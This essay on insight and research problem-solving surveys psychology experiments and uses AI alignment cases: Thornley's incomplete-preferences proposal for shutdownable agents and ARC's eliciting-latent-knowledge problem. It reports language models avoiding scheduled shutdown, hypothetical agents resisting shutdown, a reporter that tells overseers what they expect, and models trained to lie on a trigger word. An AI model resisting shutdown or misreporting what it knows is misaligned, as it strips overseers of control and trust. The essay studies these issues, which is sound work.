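Incomplete preferences are ordinary. Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. If that person were exactly indifferent, improving the mint by adding chocolate chips would make them prefer it to pistachio. Yet someone can prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint and still have no preference between either of them and pistachio. Numerical scores can't represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as two flavours whose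 scores differ.

Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to three if both runs were short or both were long. It would have no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with five, or even five thousand. Thornley uses "preference" only to describe behaviour. The agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

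That raises an obvious worry. If the agent chooses at random between long and short runs, won't it resist shutdown at random? Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so resisting only changes the probabilities. He gives the example of an agent that has turned out to care about nothing except paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip:

| | Total if it stops early | Total if it stops late | Expected total |
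| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time and compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips if the agent stops early (1 against 0) and if it stops late (3 against 2), so the agent allows shutdown. The main attraction of the proposal is that this result doesn't depend on the agent having good goals.

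The argument depends on two further premises. First, an agent with no preference between several outcomes must be unwilling to give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel would not bribe the seller to rig it. Thornley expects ordinary training to produce this unwillingness. Second, resisting must require the agent to give something up, because the argument doesn't cover resistance that requires no sacrifice.

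### Objections and the state of the proposal

The oldest objection to incomplete preferences is that they make an agent exploitable. Someone could offer it a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that end with it paying for something it could have had for free. A clever agent might foresee this and complete its own preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, because it lets past events affect present preferences. He replies that an agent can behave this way, which is all an engineer needs to know.

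Another worry is that the agent might build other agents that do resist shutdown. The main reply is that exact copies would share its indifference to how long it runs, and that it would not give up anything to build different ones in secret, so people would probably notice. This reply is less reassuring than the result about the button, because it relies on people watching.

Thorstad objects to how much such an agent may give up. In his example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it first presses a button that delays the end. An ordinary agent presses the button when doing so lets it collect more coins. One of Thornley's agents chooses at random between the short and the long game, even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad compares it to a person who argues that tax is a waste of money whether or not they go to prison, and forgets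 that paying it keeps them out. Thornley had already discussed a similar case from decision theory, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. The car's owner could argue that the money is wasted whether or not somebody smashes the windscreen, and forget that paying makes a smashed one less likely. Thornley points out that the car's owner would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than save the money and have a smashed one, whereas his agent has no such preference between a long game and a short one. This answers the charge of faulty reasoning, but it doesn't help the agent's owner, who may strongly prefer the long game's extra coins.

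Thorstad also doubts that the theorems establish the danger. They describe what an agent does before anyone has asked it to stop, and a request might change its behaviour, just as a dog that would rather eat something it found in the street drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would turn out badly, and an agent that cares about the outcome should take that into account. He cites an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on 13 language models, in which the three most capable avoided a scheduled shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time to finish a set of maths problems. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for OpenAI's o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions stopped the behaviour entirely in the three models they tested.

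These results show that a request can work when little is at stake, but not that it would work on an agent with a strong reason to continue, which is the case Thornley has in mind. He presents his proposal as a third line of defence, for when developers have failed both to give an agent the right goals and to make it dislike resisting. How much usefulness to give up for it depends largely on how often one expects the first two defences to fail.

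By 2026 the proposal had a worked-out theory and some success in small experiments. The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and hides its earlier choices from it, so its best policy is to choose a length at random. Thornley and colleagues reported in 2025 that this worked on simple agents. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained neural-network agents in small grid games like the one with the coins. According to Thorstad, the agents scored close to the maximum for both choosing lengths evenly and collecting coins within each length. *Towards shutdownable agents* continues this line of work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, and models shutdown as a game in which the AI can defer to a person, block its shutdown or cause it. The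 agents in these grid games are much simpler than one that can use the internet, and the proposal covers only part of what Soares and colleagues asked for.

### Does an impossibility theorem help?

An impossibility theorem seems to give researchers something the solver of a matchstick puzzle lacks, a list of the assumptions that together rule out a solution. Unlike a string of failed attempts, a proof shows that anyone who keeps all the assumptions will fail, and it rules out some partial fixes that might have seemed promising. Thornley says that the theorems pointed him towards incomplete preferences, and the table of conditions shows how he narrowed the options.

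An assumption on the list can also easily go unnoticed. Soares and colleagues had proved theorems of their own in 2015, about agents that maximise expected utility. Completeness is part of what "maximising expected utility" means, so they had already assumed it, but only as part of that larger concept. Thornley listed the parts separately. This resembles chunk decomposition, though the comparison is an inference, not his own description. Expected utility is a loose chunk for a decision theorist, because its parts have names and published objections, but it is closer to a tight chunk for someone who learned it as a single formula. A researcher who wants to use a theorem this way should probably rewrite its premises as the smallest separate claims that still support the proof, and ask someone from the field that invented the concepts to check them.

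However, the list covers only the assumptions Thornley made explicit. His first theorem also relies on its setting, in which an agent faces a button and no one has spoken to the agent. Thorstad objects mainly to that setting and adds a request to it. He argues that an agent that respects people's wishes will then care whether it has tried to manipulate the button. He would therefore relax one of the theorem's conditions, an option Thornley considered but judged too unreliable. Both can accept the proof and still disagree about which premise to give up, because that depends on what training can achieve.

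Dropping completeness also did not solve the problem by itself. Preferences can be incomplete in many ways, most of which would not help with shutdown. Thornley still had to choose which pairs to leave unranked, deal with the possibility that the agent would resist shutdown at random, and find a way to train the agent. People who draw outside the square in the nine-dot puzzle are in much the same position, because they have more lines to try but little idea which ones will work.

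Benson-Tilsen wants researchers to question their assumptions, but he warns of a trap he calls the "Outside the Box" box. Newcomers to alignment often ask what alignment is, or what AI should be aligned to. He thinks these questions are important and lack satisfactory answers, but that people often ask them because the assumptions behind them are the easiest to question. They then miss what someone in the field is trying to tell them about why earlier ideas failed. In the shutdown problem, the easy question might be why anyone would build an AI that wants anything. That is a fair question, but it doesn't help a developer who is already building agents that pursue goals. Thornley's question about completeness was harder to think of, and he could ask it only because he had studied in detail how earlier attempts failed.

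## Can a new description of the problem be produced on purpose?

An ordinary checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the whole board?

The 62 remaining squares are exactly enough for 31 dominoes, so most people start placing dominoes and keep ending up with two squares they cannot cover. There are far too many arrangements to try them all, but the colours of the squares show that none can work. The two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A domino always covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each.

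A solver who finds this proof has re-encoded the board, describing it as two sets of squares instead of one. In matchstick arithmetic, by contrast, the solver drops a false assumption.

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied the puzzle in *In Search of Insight* (1990). They mention a chemical engineering student who worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. In their main experiment, each person got one of four boards: a blank one, a coloured one, one with the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, or one with "bread" and "butter". The experimenters gave hints to people who were stuck. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as those with the blank one, and needed one hint on average instead of about three. The other two groups came in between. "Bread" and "butter" probably helped more because they are odd things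 to find on a checkerboard and obviously belong together, whereas colours are normal there and easy to ignore.

Successful solvers noticed that the two squares left over at the end of a failed attempt always matched in colour or word. Kaplan and Simon argued that people search for a better description as well as for a solution, and that looking for what stays the same across attempts narrows the search for a description. *What makes an insight problem?* treats their work as an exception among theories that explain thinking as a search through possibilities, which had otherwise explained little about insight.

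Comparing failed attempts can suggest a new description of the problem as well as expose a false assumption. But the feature that stayed the same across failed attempts was easiest to see when the experimenters had already labelled the squares on the board. An alignment researcher starts without labels and has to guess which ones to use.

### Seeing past an object's usual use

Several psychologists have tried to teach people to produce new descriptions. Most started from functional fixedness, the tendency to think only of an object's usual use. In Karl Duncker's experiment, people had to fix a candle to a wall so that it could burn upright, using matches and a box of drawing pins. They tried to pin the candle to the wall or stick it on with melted wax. The solution is to empty the box and pin it to the wall as a shelf, but people saw the box as a container for the pins.

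Tony McCaffrey's generic parts technique helps people find what they overlook in such objects. *BrainSwarming, blockchain, and bioethics* sets out the two questions the solver asks about each object. One is whether it can be broken down further, and if so, the solver lists the parts. The other is whether its description implies a use, and if so, the solver replaces the description with a neutral one. *Innovation relies on the obscure* (Bownds, 2012) relates McCaffrey's example of fastening two heavy steel rings together with a candle, a match and a steel cube. Melted wax is too weak, but the candle also contains a wick. The word "wick" implies burning, and a neutral description would be "a piece of string". The solver can scrape off the wax with the edge of the cube and tie the rings together with the string.

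McCaffrey's paper, *Innovation Relies on the Obscure*, reports that people trained in the technique solved on average 67% more problems than a control group. That figure is relative, so if the control group had solved 30% of the problems, the trained group would have solved 50%. The two groups' averages were about 1.6 standard deviations apart, which is a very large effect by the standards of psychology. However, the test consisted of eight insight problems, and the technique is well matched to such problems because McCaffrey developed it from the observation that solving them depends on noticing an obscure feature.

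Ahmed, at Cardiff University, tested a simpler routine in *Mitigating the Effects of Implicit Constraints in Verbal Insight Problem Solving*. The solver picks an object, names something it could do, and checks whether that would solve the problem, repeating this until no more uses come to mind before moving on to the next object. Twelve students practised the routine, and twelve others did a word-association task. On three problems that needed an unusual use for an object, the trained students solved 39% (14 solutions) and the others 6% (2 solutions). On three other riddles, both groups solved 22%.

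Some of the gain may have come from the examples used in training. One of the three problems was Norman Maier's hatrack problem, which people solve by wedging poles between floor and ceiling with a clamp. The worked example in the training, also based on Maier, showed students how to brace poles against the ceiling with clamps. These students may have remembered that solution rather than discovered a new use for a clamp.

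Patrick and Ahmed published this experiment in 2014 together with another, in which people learned to look for ambiguous words and for names that might belong to animals. For example, in one riddle Anthony and Cleopatra lie dead on the floor next to a broken bowl, and the answer is that they are goldfish. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Approaches to Training Insight* (MacGregor, Cunningham and Walinga, 2020), trained people solved 49% of riddles of the kinds they had trained for, while untrained people solved 15%. The training again made no significant difference to other kinds.

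Training can carry over more widely. In a 2006 experiment by Evangelia Chrysikou, people practised putting everyday objects into unusual categories. They then solved 54% to 61% of a mixed set of insight problems, compared with 34% to 42% in the control groups. Ahmed suggests they had learned not to rely on their first interpretation.

### Checking a description against the text

A stuck researcher does not know which kind of obstacle is in the way, so a method that works on only one kind is of limited use. Patrick, Ahmed and colleagues tried a more general method in *A cognitive procedure for representation change in verbal insight problems*. They trained people to look for inconsistencies between their interpretation of a riddle and the riddle's wording.

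An early version of the training, in Ahmed's thesis, used a riddle about Archie and Ben, two rival professional golfers. During a game, each has scored 30 when Ben hits a bad shot. Archie immediately adds 10 to his own score, hits a good shot and wins. They are playing tennis, but a reader could interpret the riddle as being about two friends playing golf. The text doesn't state that they are friends or that the game is golf.

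In the first of the published experiments that MacGregor and colleagues list, people with this training solved 68% of the riddles, compared with 39% for those who had only practised on riddles and 30% for those with no preparation. In the second, people who were only told that such riddles mislead solved 30%, the same as untrained people, while those with the full training solved 60%. In the third, people tested 48 hours after training still solved 62%, compared with 25% for untrained people. But in one of Ahmed's own experiments, asking people to explain and justify their thinking as they worked also helped, so some of the benefit may come just from putting an interpretation into words.

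This method would be easy to use in research. A researcher could write down what a problem requires, go back to the paper that posed it, and mark every claim in their description that the paper does not make. This works only as far as the paper states the problem correctly, which is often doubtful for conceptual problems.

MacGregor and colleagues reviewed 30 experiments on training insight. Of the 27 they considered interpretable, 24 found some significant benefit. Training to change how people see a problem helped in 19 of 21 tests, compared with 4 of 7 for training to produce many or unusual ideas. These figures are probably too favourable, because the review covered only peer-reviewed journals, which are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. MacGregor and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly. Training people to see a problem differently worked better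 than training them to produce many ideas, but in the first experiment this was true only when people heard the instructions rather than read them.

Some methods helped only under certain conditions. *Can Contraries Prompt Intuition in Insight Problem Solving?* tested training in which people restated the features of a spatial puzzle as their opposites, such as slanted lines instead of vertical ones. According to MacGregor and colleagues, groups solved 41% of the puzzles with the training and 32% without it, but individuals solved 23% with it and 28% without it.

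### Writing down how the elements relate

These methods mostly examine one object or assumption at a time. In *Relational encoding promotes creative insight for problem-solving*, Kurtz, Haley and colleagues (2025) had people consider pairs. One problem was Maier's two-string problem, in which two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. The solution is to tie a pair of pliers to one string and set it swinging. Someone who considers the pliers alone may think of gripping and cutting, while someone who considers them together with the string may think of tying the two together, and then of how the string would swing.

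In the first experiment, students got either the two-string problem or a problem about getting a peanut out of a bucket. (The solution is to carry water to the bucket in a soaked towel until the peanut floats up.) Half also had to complete ten sentences of the form "____ can relate to ____ in the following way". Students who completed the sentences solved their problem more often (29 of 68, or 43%) than students who got only the problem (15 of 68, or 22%). The gain was similar on both problems, but only the two-string result was statistically significant by itself.

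Among the students who wrote down relations, 77% of those who solved the problem had written the crucial one, such as tying the pliers to the string, compared with 22% of those who failed. This doesn't show that writing it led to the solution, because the problem was at the top of the same page and students could have solved it before writing down the relation they had used. Some students wrote down the crucial relation but didn't see what to do with it.

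Because peanuts do not always float, Kurtz and colleagues later replaced the peanut with a wooden coin and tested 77 more people, 44% of whom succeeded. They did not repeat the control condition.

The first experiment also doesn't show whether any extra task would have helped, because it compared relational encoding with no task at all. Kurtz and colleagues had tried a control group that listed each object's features separately, but decided against it because they couldn't tell whether this task was harmless or made people worse.

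Their second experiment used a new problem and two comparison groups. A person on a beach has to move hot coals 100 yards, all at once, using only a volleyball, a bottle of beer, and the surrounding rocks and sand. The ideal solution is to break the bottle on the rocks, cut the ball open with the glass, line it with sand and scoop the coals into it. One group wrote down relations between nine pairs of these objects. A control group did a memory task, filling in words missing from the problem text. A third group listed properties that matter only in particular situations, such as a pencil's ability to float, which matters when someone drops it in a pond.

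| Group | People | Ideal solution | Complete but less detailed | Partial | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory task | 54 | 9% | 30% | 43% | 19% |
| Unusual properties | 42 | 10% | 33% | 40% | 17% |
| Relations | 49 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 12% |

Listing unusual properties made almost no difference. Kurtz and colleagues conclude that thinking about relations helps and that just any demanding task does not.

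Kurtz and colleagues report a significant difference between the relations group and the memory group (p = 0.03), but their test treats the memory group's percentages as exact, although they come from only 54 people. The usual chi-square test, which allows for chance in both groups, gives a p-value of about 0.29 for the same counts, so a difference of this size could easily be luck. The difference on a second measure is unlikely to be chance. Raters gave points for unconventional uses of the objects, and the relations group averaged 5.5 points against 4.0 for the memory group. The property group averaged 4.8, which was not significantly different from either.

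The comparison with that group is also uneven. Its members listed properties before seeing the problem, because people in a trial run who had already seen it often wrote only about that problem, while the relations group read the problem first. The relations group's task also took longer, and among the subset of people Kurtz and colleagues timed, those with higher creativity scores had spent longer on the solution.

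The first experiment gives reasonable evidence that writing down relations is better than doing nothing extra. But neither experiment shows convincingly that the benefit comes from the relations rather than from spending more time on the objects in the problem. In the second experiment, the experimenters also chose the objects and the pairs. Kurtz and colleagues say the method may not help someone who has divided the problem into the wrong elements, although relating those elements might sometimes reveal a better division.

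Durso and colleagues found more evidence that relations matter. They asked people to judge how closely the concepts in a puzzle were related. People who had solved the puzzle gave different judgements from people who had failed to solve it and from people who had been given the answer. So being told the solution may not give people the same understanding of the problem as finding it.

Functional fixedness may matter less as problems get harder. Munoz Rubke (2018) taught people to use tools in different ways and then gave them mechanical puzzles. Misleading knowledge of what the tools were for caused impasses in simple puzzles but not in harder ones. If research problems are like the harder puzzles, finding new uses for familiar ideas will not be enough.

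### Does it help to handle the materials?

Another way to get a new description might be to build the problem and play with it. Some experiments found that people solve more puzzles when they can move the pieces, but a larger study with nine problems found a benefit for only one, which required stacking coins. *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?* (Macchi, Inglese and Caravona, 2026) tested this with another puzzle that requires a third dimension. People had to make four equilateral triangles from six pencils, which is possible only by building a pyramid. With real pencils, 14 of 43 people succeeded (33%), compared with 12 of 44 (27%) using pen and paper, a difference well within chance. Success differed much more by field of study, with 47% of science, technology, engineering and mathematics students solving the puzzle, compared with 12% of the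 others.

Macchi and colleagues then gave other students the matchstick sum I = II + II, whose solution requires taking a stick from the plus sign. Of those who saw it in ordinary stylised lines, 47% solved it, compared with 79% of those who saw a photograph of the same sum made from real matchsticks. The second group couldn't touch the matchsticks, but the photograph showed that the plus sign was one match lying across another. Macchi and colleagues argue that objects help when they correct a misunderstanding, whether or not people handle them.

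Wording can have the same effect. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, most people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Macchi and colleagues report that the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 90% when people were asked for the price of both. This effect is far larger than any of the training methods achieved, but whoever rewrote the question already knew what people were getting wrong.

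This suggests that researchers should be selective about toy models and diagrams. A model that only lets them rearrange the same pieces may be no better than the pencils. A more useful model would show how something they treat as a single unit is made up of parts.

### An illustration: getting an AI to report what it knows

Nobody seems to have tested relational encoding on a research question. Kurtz and colleagues think that it might help experts with large problems, but that the elements of those problems would be harder to identify. The example below only illustrates how it could work, using a conceptual alignment problem whose main obstacle researchers already know.

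In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, published a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on how to find out what an AI knows, a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. Part of the AI is a predictor, a neural network that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. The AI looks for actions after which the video should show the diamond safely in place.

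But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would still look fine. A predictor that forecasts this video correctly may well contain the information that the diamond is gone, because the forecast depends on what the camera will be pointing at. People would like to extract this information.

The obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train it on cases where they are confident of the answer and hope it also answers truthfully when they cannot tell.

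One way to divide this into elements is to list the diamond, the video, the predictor, the person, the reporter and the answers used in training. That makes 15 pairs, including these:

| Pair | How the two relate |
| --- | --- |
| Diamond and video | The diamond usually causes the image of a diamond, but a picture can cause it too |
| Video and predictor | Training rewards the predictor for forecasting the video |
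| Diamond and predictor | The predictor may keep track of the diamond, because this helps it forecast the video |
| Person and video | The person watches the video and forms a belief about the diamond |
| Person and training answers | The person writes down what they believe |
| Reporter and training answers | Training rewards the reporter for giving the same answers |
| Reporter and predictor | The reporter can use anything in the predictor's internal state |

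The relation between the person and the training answers exposes the obstacle. The answers record what the person believes, so training rewards the reporter for matching those beliefs. The reporter could do this by translating what the predictor knows about the diamond, or by working out what a person watching the video would believe and saying that. As long as the person is right about every training case, both kinds of reporter give the same answers, so training cannot separate them. They differ when the thief has put up the picture, because the second kind then says that the diamond is safe.

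Christiano and colleagues call these two reporters the direct translator and the human simulator. Having more careful people write the answers does not solve the problem, because a reporter can learn to simulate them too. The human simulator may also be easier to learn, because the direct translator has to match a human idea such as "diamond" to whatever concepts the predictor uses, and these may be very different from ours.

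The list looks more powerful than it is, because hindsight guided the choice of elements. Someone who left the training answers off the list might have written only that the person teaches the reporter to answer questions, which sounds harmless. McCaffrey's second question leads to the same obstacle with less preparation. "Reporter" implies a use, since it names what people want the network to do. A neutral description would be "a network trained to give the answers that people gave", which doesn't imply that the answers are true. Both methods may help most with elements that have reassuring names.

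The Alignment Research Center had found the obstacle by another method. One researcher proposes a way to train the reporter, and another tries to describe a situation, however contrived, in which that training would produce a human simulator. The 2021 report describes a possible failure for each of a series of proposals, such as favouring simpler or faster reporters. In early 2022 the Center held a contest for new proposals, received 197 and paid $274,000 in prizes. None of the proposals solved the problem.

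Later in 2022 Christiano restated the problem so that people could ask whether the video shows a diamond for the usual reason, instead of asking the AI whether the diamond is there. They would collect cases in which they are confident that nobody has tampered with the camera, find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases, and flag any new case that the explanation does not cover. Christiano called this mechanistic anomaly detection. In terms of the table, the question is now about the relation between the diamond and the video rather than about the reporter, and nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

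The new version has its own difficulties. The method could raise a false alarm over something harmless but unfamiliar. It also needs a precise account of what it means to explain a neural network's behaviour, and the Center has since worked mostly on that. The Center looks for mathematical arguments that estimate how a network will behave and that, unlike proofs, can be overturned by new information.

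Other researchers have tested more modest versions of the problem on language models. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer, even for questions harder than those the classifiers had been trained on. This shows that a model can hold information that contradicts its output, and that people can sometimes extract it. But Mallen and colleagues could check their results because they knew the right answers. A solution to the original problem must work when nobody can check, even in the worst case, and by the end of 2025 nobody had found one.

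## Does setting the problem aside help?

Incubation means setting an unsolved problem aside for a time and then returning to it. It requires less work on the problem than the techniques described so far.

Psychologists test whether setting a problem aside helps by giving two groups the same total working time. One group might work on a puzzle for 20 minutes without stopping. The other works for ten minutes, does something else for ten, then works on the puzzle for another ten. If the second group solves the puzzle more often, extra working time can't be the reason. Experimenters usually fill the break with another task, because people who sit quietly may keep thinking about the puzzle.

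This comparison doesn't count the time spent on the break. The second group finishes ten minutes later than the first, and people who worked for the full 30 minutes might have done better still. But a researcher with other useful work loses little by taking a break, so the comparison is about right for researchers.

### How much a break helps

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that breaks helped by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, put the figure at 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.25 to 0.53. If 30% of people solved a puzzle without a break, effects of this size would raise that to roughly 40% to 45% with one.

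How much a break helps depends on the task. According to Sio and Ormerod, breaks help most when people must list many ideas, such as uses for a brick, and less with insight problems. Breaks also helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and less when they spent the break on something demanding. With word-based insight problems, doing an easy task during the break worked better than resting. Liu and colleagues, however, found that the difficulty of the break task made no difference.

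As with the experiments on training, both averages may be too high because journals prefer to publish positive results. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024), in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, found signs of this bias in 169 studies of creativity training, a neighbouring field. Some negative results on breaks are published, such as Kazemian, Borhani and colleagues (2024), *Some effects of sex and culture on creativity, no effect of incubation*.

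Another negative result comes from the kind of puzzle that requires a change of representation. Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, gave 77 people a matchstick sum, the nine-dot puzzle and a puzzle that requires stacking coins. Everyone had up to a minute for each puzzle and later up to five minutes for any they had not solved. About half had a break of some four hours in between, and the others went straight on:

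| Puzzle | Solved at the second attempt, after a break | Solved at the second attempt, without a break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matchstick sum | 78% | 79% |
| Nine dots | 32% | 27% |
| Eight coins | 32% | 33% |

Participants also watched videos of ten magic tricks and tried to work out how the magician did them. At the second attempt, they explained about 1.4 more tricks on average, with or without a break. Schönauer and colleagues suspect that breaks help people find distant associations between words, which many other experiments test, but don't help them see a problem differently.

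The experiment is too small to establish that. An effect of the size Liu and colleagues found would explain about 4% of the differences between people, and an experiment with 77 people would probably miss it. A minute may also be too short to reach an impasse, as Schönauer and colleagues acknowledge.

### What might happen during a break

Kaplan and Davidson (1989), in *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects*, compare several explanations of why breaks help. Each makes different predictions:

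| Explanation | What happens during the break | When a break should help most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgetting | Wrong ideas fade | When the solver is fixated on a wrong idea |
| Unconscious work | The mind continues to work on the problem without the solver noticing | When the break task leaves some mental capacity free |
| Rest | The solver recovers from fatigue | When the solver is tired and does nothing demanding |
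| Useful cues | The solver happens to come across something relevant | When the break offers new and relevant experiences |

Rest probably doesn't fully explain why breaks help, because with verbal problems an easy task helped more than doing nothing. Ten minutes with a puzzle is also unlikely to exhaust many people, though a month on a problem may well exhaust a researcher.

In 1966, Herbert Simon proposed a version of the forgetting theory in which people forget the details of their failed attempts but keep some of what they learned, so they start again with more knowledge and less bias. One way to test this is to give people misleading hints, which should make a break more useful if the theory is right. Liu and colleagues found that such hints did change the effect of a break. But they call the effect "stronger and more negative" and also take it as a sign that breaks encourage unconventional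 thinking, so the result is hard to count as evidence for or against the forgetting theory.

Unconscious work is the most popular explanation, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré considered it beyond dispute. Kaplan and Davidson think far less happens outside awareness. They accept that some memories fade and others become easier to recall, but they think any work that involves a series of steps is conscious, even if people later forget having done it. They quote J. E. Teeple, a scientist who answered a questionnaire about creative thinking in 1931. Ideas sometimes came to him while he was reading a detective story on a train. Once, he checked the time and realized he had been looking at the same page for nearly three-quarters of an hour. If he hadn't checked, he would presumably have believed that the idea came without any conscious work.

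Macchi, Turco and colleagues (2026), in *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, looked for physical signs of unconscious work. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers measured the pupils of 82 students who were doing simple sums. Some had just tried an insight problem and would return to it afterward, while others did only the sums. The pupils of those who went on to solve the problem stayed wide throughout the sums. In everyone else, the pupils gradually narrowed. Macchi and colleagues conclude that the solvers were working on the problem unconsciously. But the sums were easy enough that students could also have thought about the problem consciously. The solvers may also have been people who put more effort into everything, including the sums.

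### Coming across something useful

In the legend, Archimedes has to find the volume of a crown without melting it down. He gives up, gets into a bath, sees the water rise, and realises he can measure the water the crown displaces. Colleen Seifert and colleagues developed a theory of how this kind of insight happens, called opportunistic assimilation. According to the theory, people who reach an impasse store the problem in memory as unfinished, and it comes back to mind if they later come across something that fits it.

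Christensen and Schunn (2005), in *Spontaneous Access and Analogical Incubation Effects*, tested this with 40 students who played the editor of a puzzle magazine. Each worked on eight insight problems. Occasionally a "secretary" interrupted with another puzzle, and the student had to read its solution and then rate its difficulty. Four of these extra puzzles each had the same structure as one of the eight problems, and four were unrelated. For example, a problem about a tennis tournament had a counterpart about Vikings who fight each other to get into Valhalla. Nobody told the students about the connection.

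After reading a related puzzle, the students thought of the matching unsolved problem more often than they did after unrelated puzzles, and they then did better on it. This is good evidence that a chance encounter can explain some of the benefit of breaks, but the conditions made the cue easy to notice and use. It came with a complete solution during the same session, and each student had only a few problems to match it with. Christensen and Schunn also admit that the pairs were similar in subject as well as structure, as with a tennis match and a fight.

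Their review of earlier experiments is less encouraging. A 1969 study found that seeing pictures related to the solution during a break helped people, but a 1976 attempt to repeat it failed. A 1988 study found an effect in one of its two experiments. In a large 2002 study, people saw words associated with the answers to word puzzles, with no significant benefit.

Two other findings suggest when cues are likely to work. Seifert and colleagues asked people difficult factual questions and later showed them relevant information in passing. The information helped only people who had already reached an impasse on the question. Andrea Patalano and Seifert found that people remember unsolved problems better than solved ones only when they have few unsolved ones. Someone stuck on 20 problems may therefore be less likely to notice a clue to any of them than someone stuck on only a few.

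### Sleep

The best-known evidence that sleep leads to insight comes from a 2004 experiment by Ullrich Wagner and colleagues. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) describes the task. People had to reduce strings of the digits 1, 4 and 9 to a single digit. If the first two digits were the same, the result was that digit. If they differed, the result was whichever of 1, 4 and 9 was not in the pair. People then combined the result with the next digit in the same way, and so on to the end of the string. For example, the string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4 gives the results 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 9, so the answer is 9.

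The string contains a shortcut that the students weren't told about. The last three results always repeat the previous three in reverse order, so the second result is also the final answer. After practising, three groups of 22 students each had an eight-hour break. In the group that slept during the break, 13 students found the shortcut, compared with five in each of the two groups that stayed awake. Two more groups of 20 students each had no break, and five students in each found it.

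Several later experiments also compared sleep with wakefulness:

- *Number shortcut, whole night.* *Overnight exposure to pink noise could jeopardize sleep-dependent insight and pattern detection* describes an attempt to repeat Wagner's result. One group slept in silence and another with pink noise, a steady sound a little like rain.
- *Number shortcut, 20-minute rest.* For Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, people rested in a chair with a bottle in one hand, which would fall and wake them as they dozed off. Thomas Edison is said to have used a similar method. Recordings of brain activity showed who had stayed awake, who had slept only lightly and who had slept more deeply.
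- *Colour shortcut, 20-minute rest.* Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task*, set out to repeat the bottle experiment with a different task and registered their predictions in advance. People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Partway through, without warning, the colour of the dots began to give away the answer.
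- *Riddle, 90-minute break.* Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, asked how Zoe could throw a stone that lands in the sky. She is playing hopscotch, and French children call the last space "the sky". Some of the people who napped reached REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams.

| Experiment | Succeeded after staying awake | Succeeded after sleep |
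| --- | --- | --- |
| Wagner and colleagues | 5 of 22 (in each of two groups) | 13 of 22 |
| *Overnight exposure to pink noise* | None | 4 of 22 in silence, 1 of 25 with noise |
| Lacaux and colleagues | 15 of 49 | 20 of 24 after light sleep, 2 of 14 after deeper sleep |
| Löwe and colleagues | 10 of 18 | 14 of 22 after light sleep, 24 of 28 after deeper sleep |
| Bieth and colleagues | 4 of 20 | 5 of 44 with REM sleep, 1 of 20 without |

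The attempt to repeat Wagner's experiment found a difference in the same direction, but chance could easily have produced it. The two experiments with short rests contradict each other. Participants who reached deeper sleep had a success rate of 14% in one and 86% in the other, and light sleep had a clear advantage over staying awake only in the first.

The researchers in these two experiments could not control how deeply each person slept. They sorted people into groups afterwards, so people who doze lightly in a chair may differ from the others in other ways. Lacaux and colleagues checked whether light sleepers were simply better at finding the shortcut. Only three of the sixteen people who found it before the rest period went on to sleep lightly, which suggests that they were not. The different tasks may explain part of the contradiction between the experiments, but with groups this small,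 chance may explain much of it too.

For someone who is stuck, the task used in the experiments matters more than the disagreement. People in the shortcut experiments already have a method that works and could keep using it, so they are not at an impasse. They succeed by noticing a pattern in something they have done dozens of times. Even if sleep helps with that, it may not help someone who has run out of ideas.

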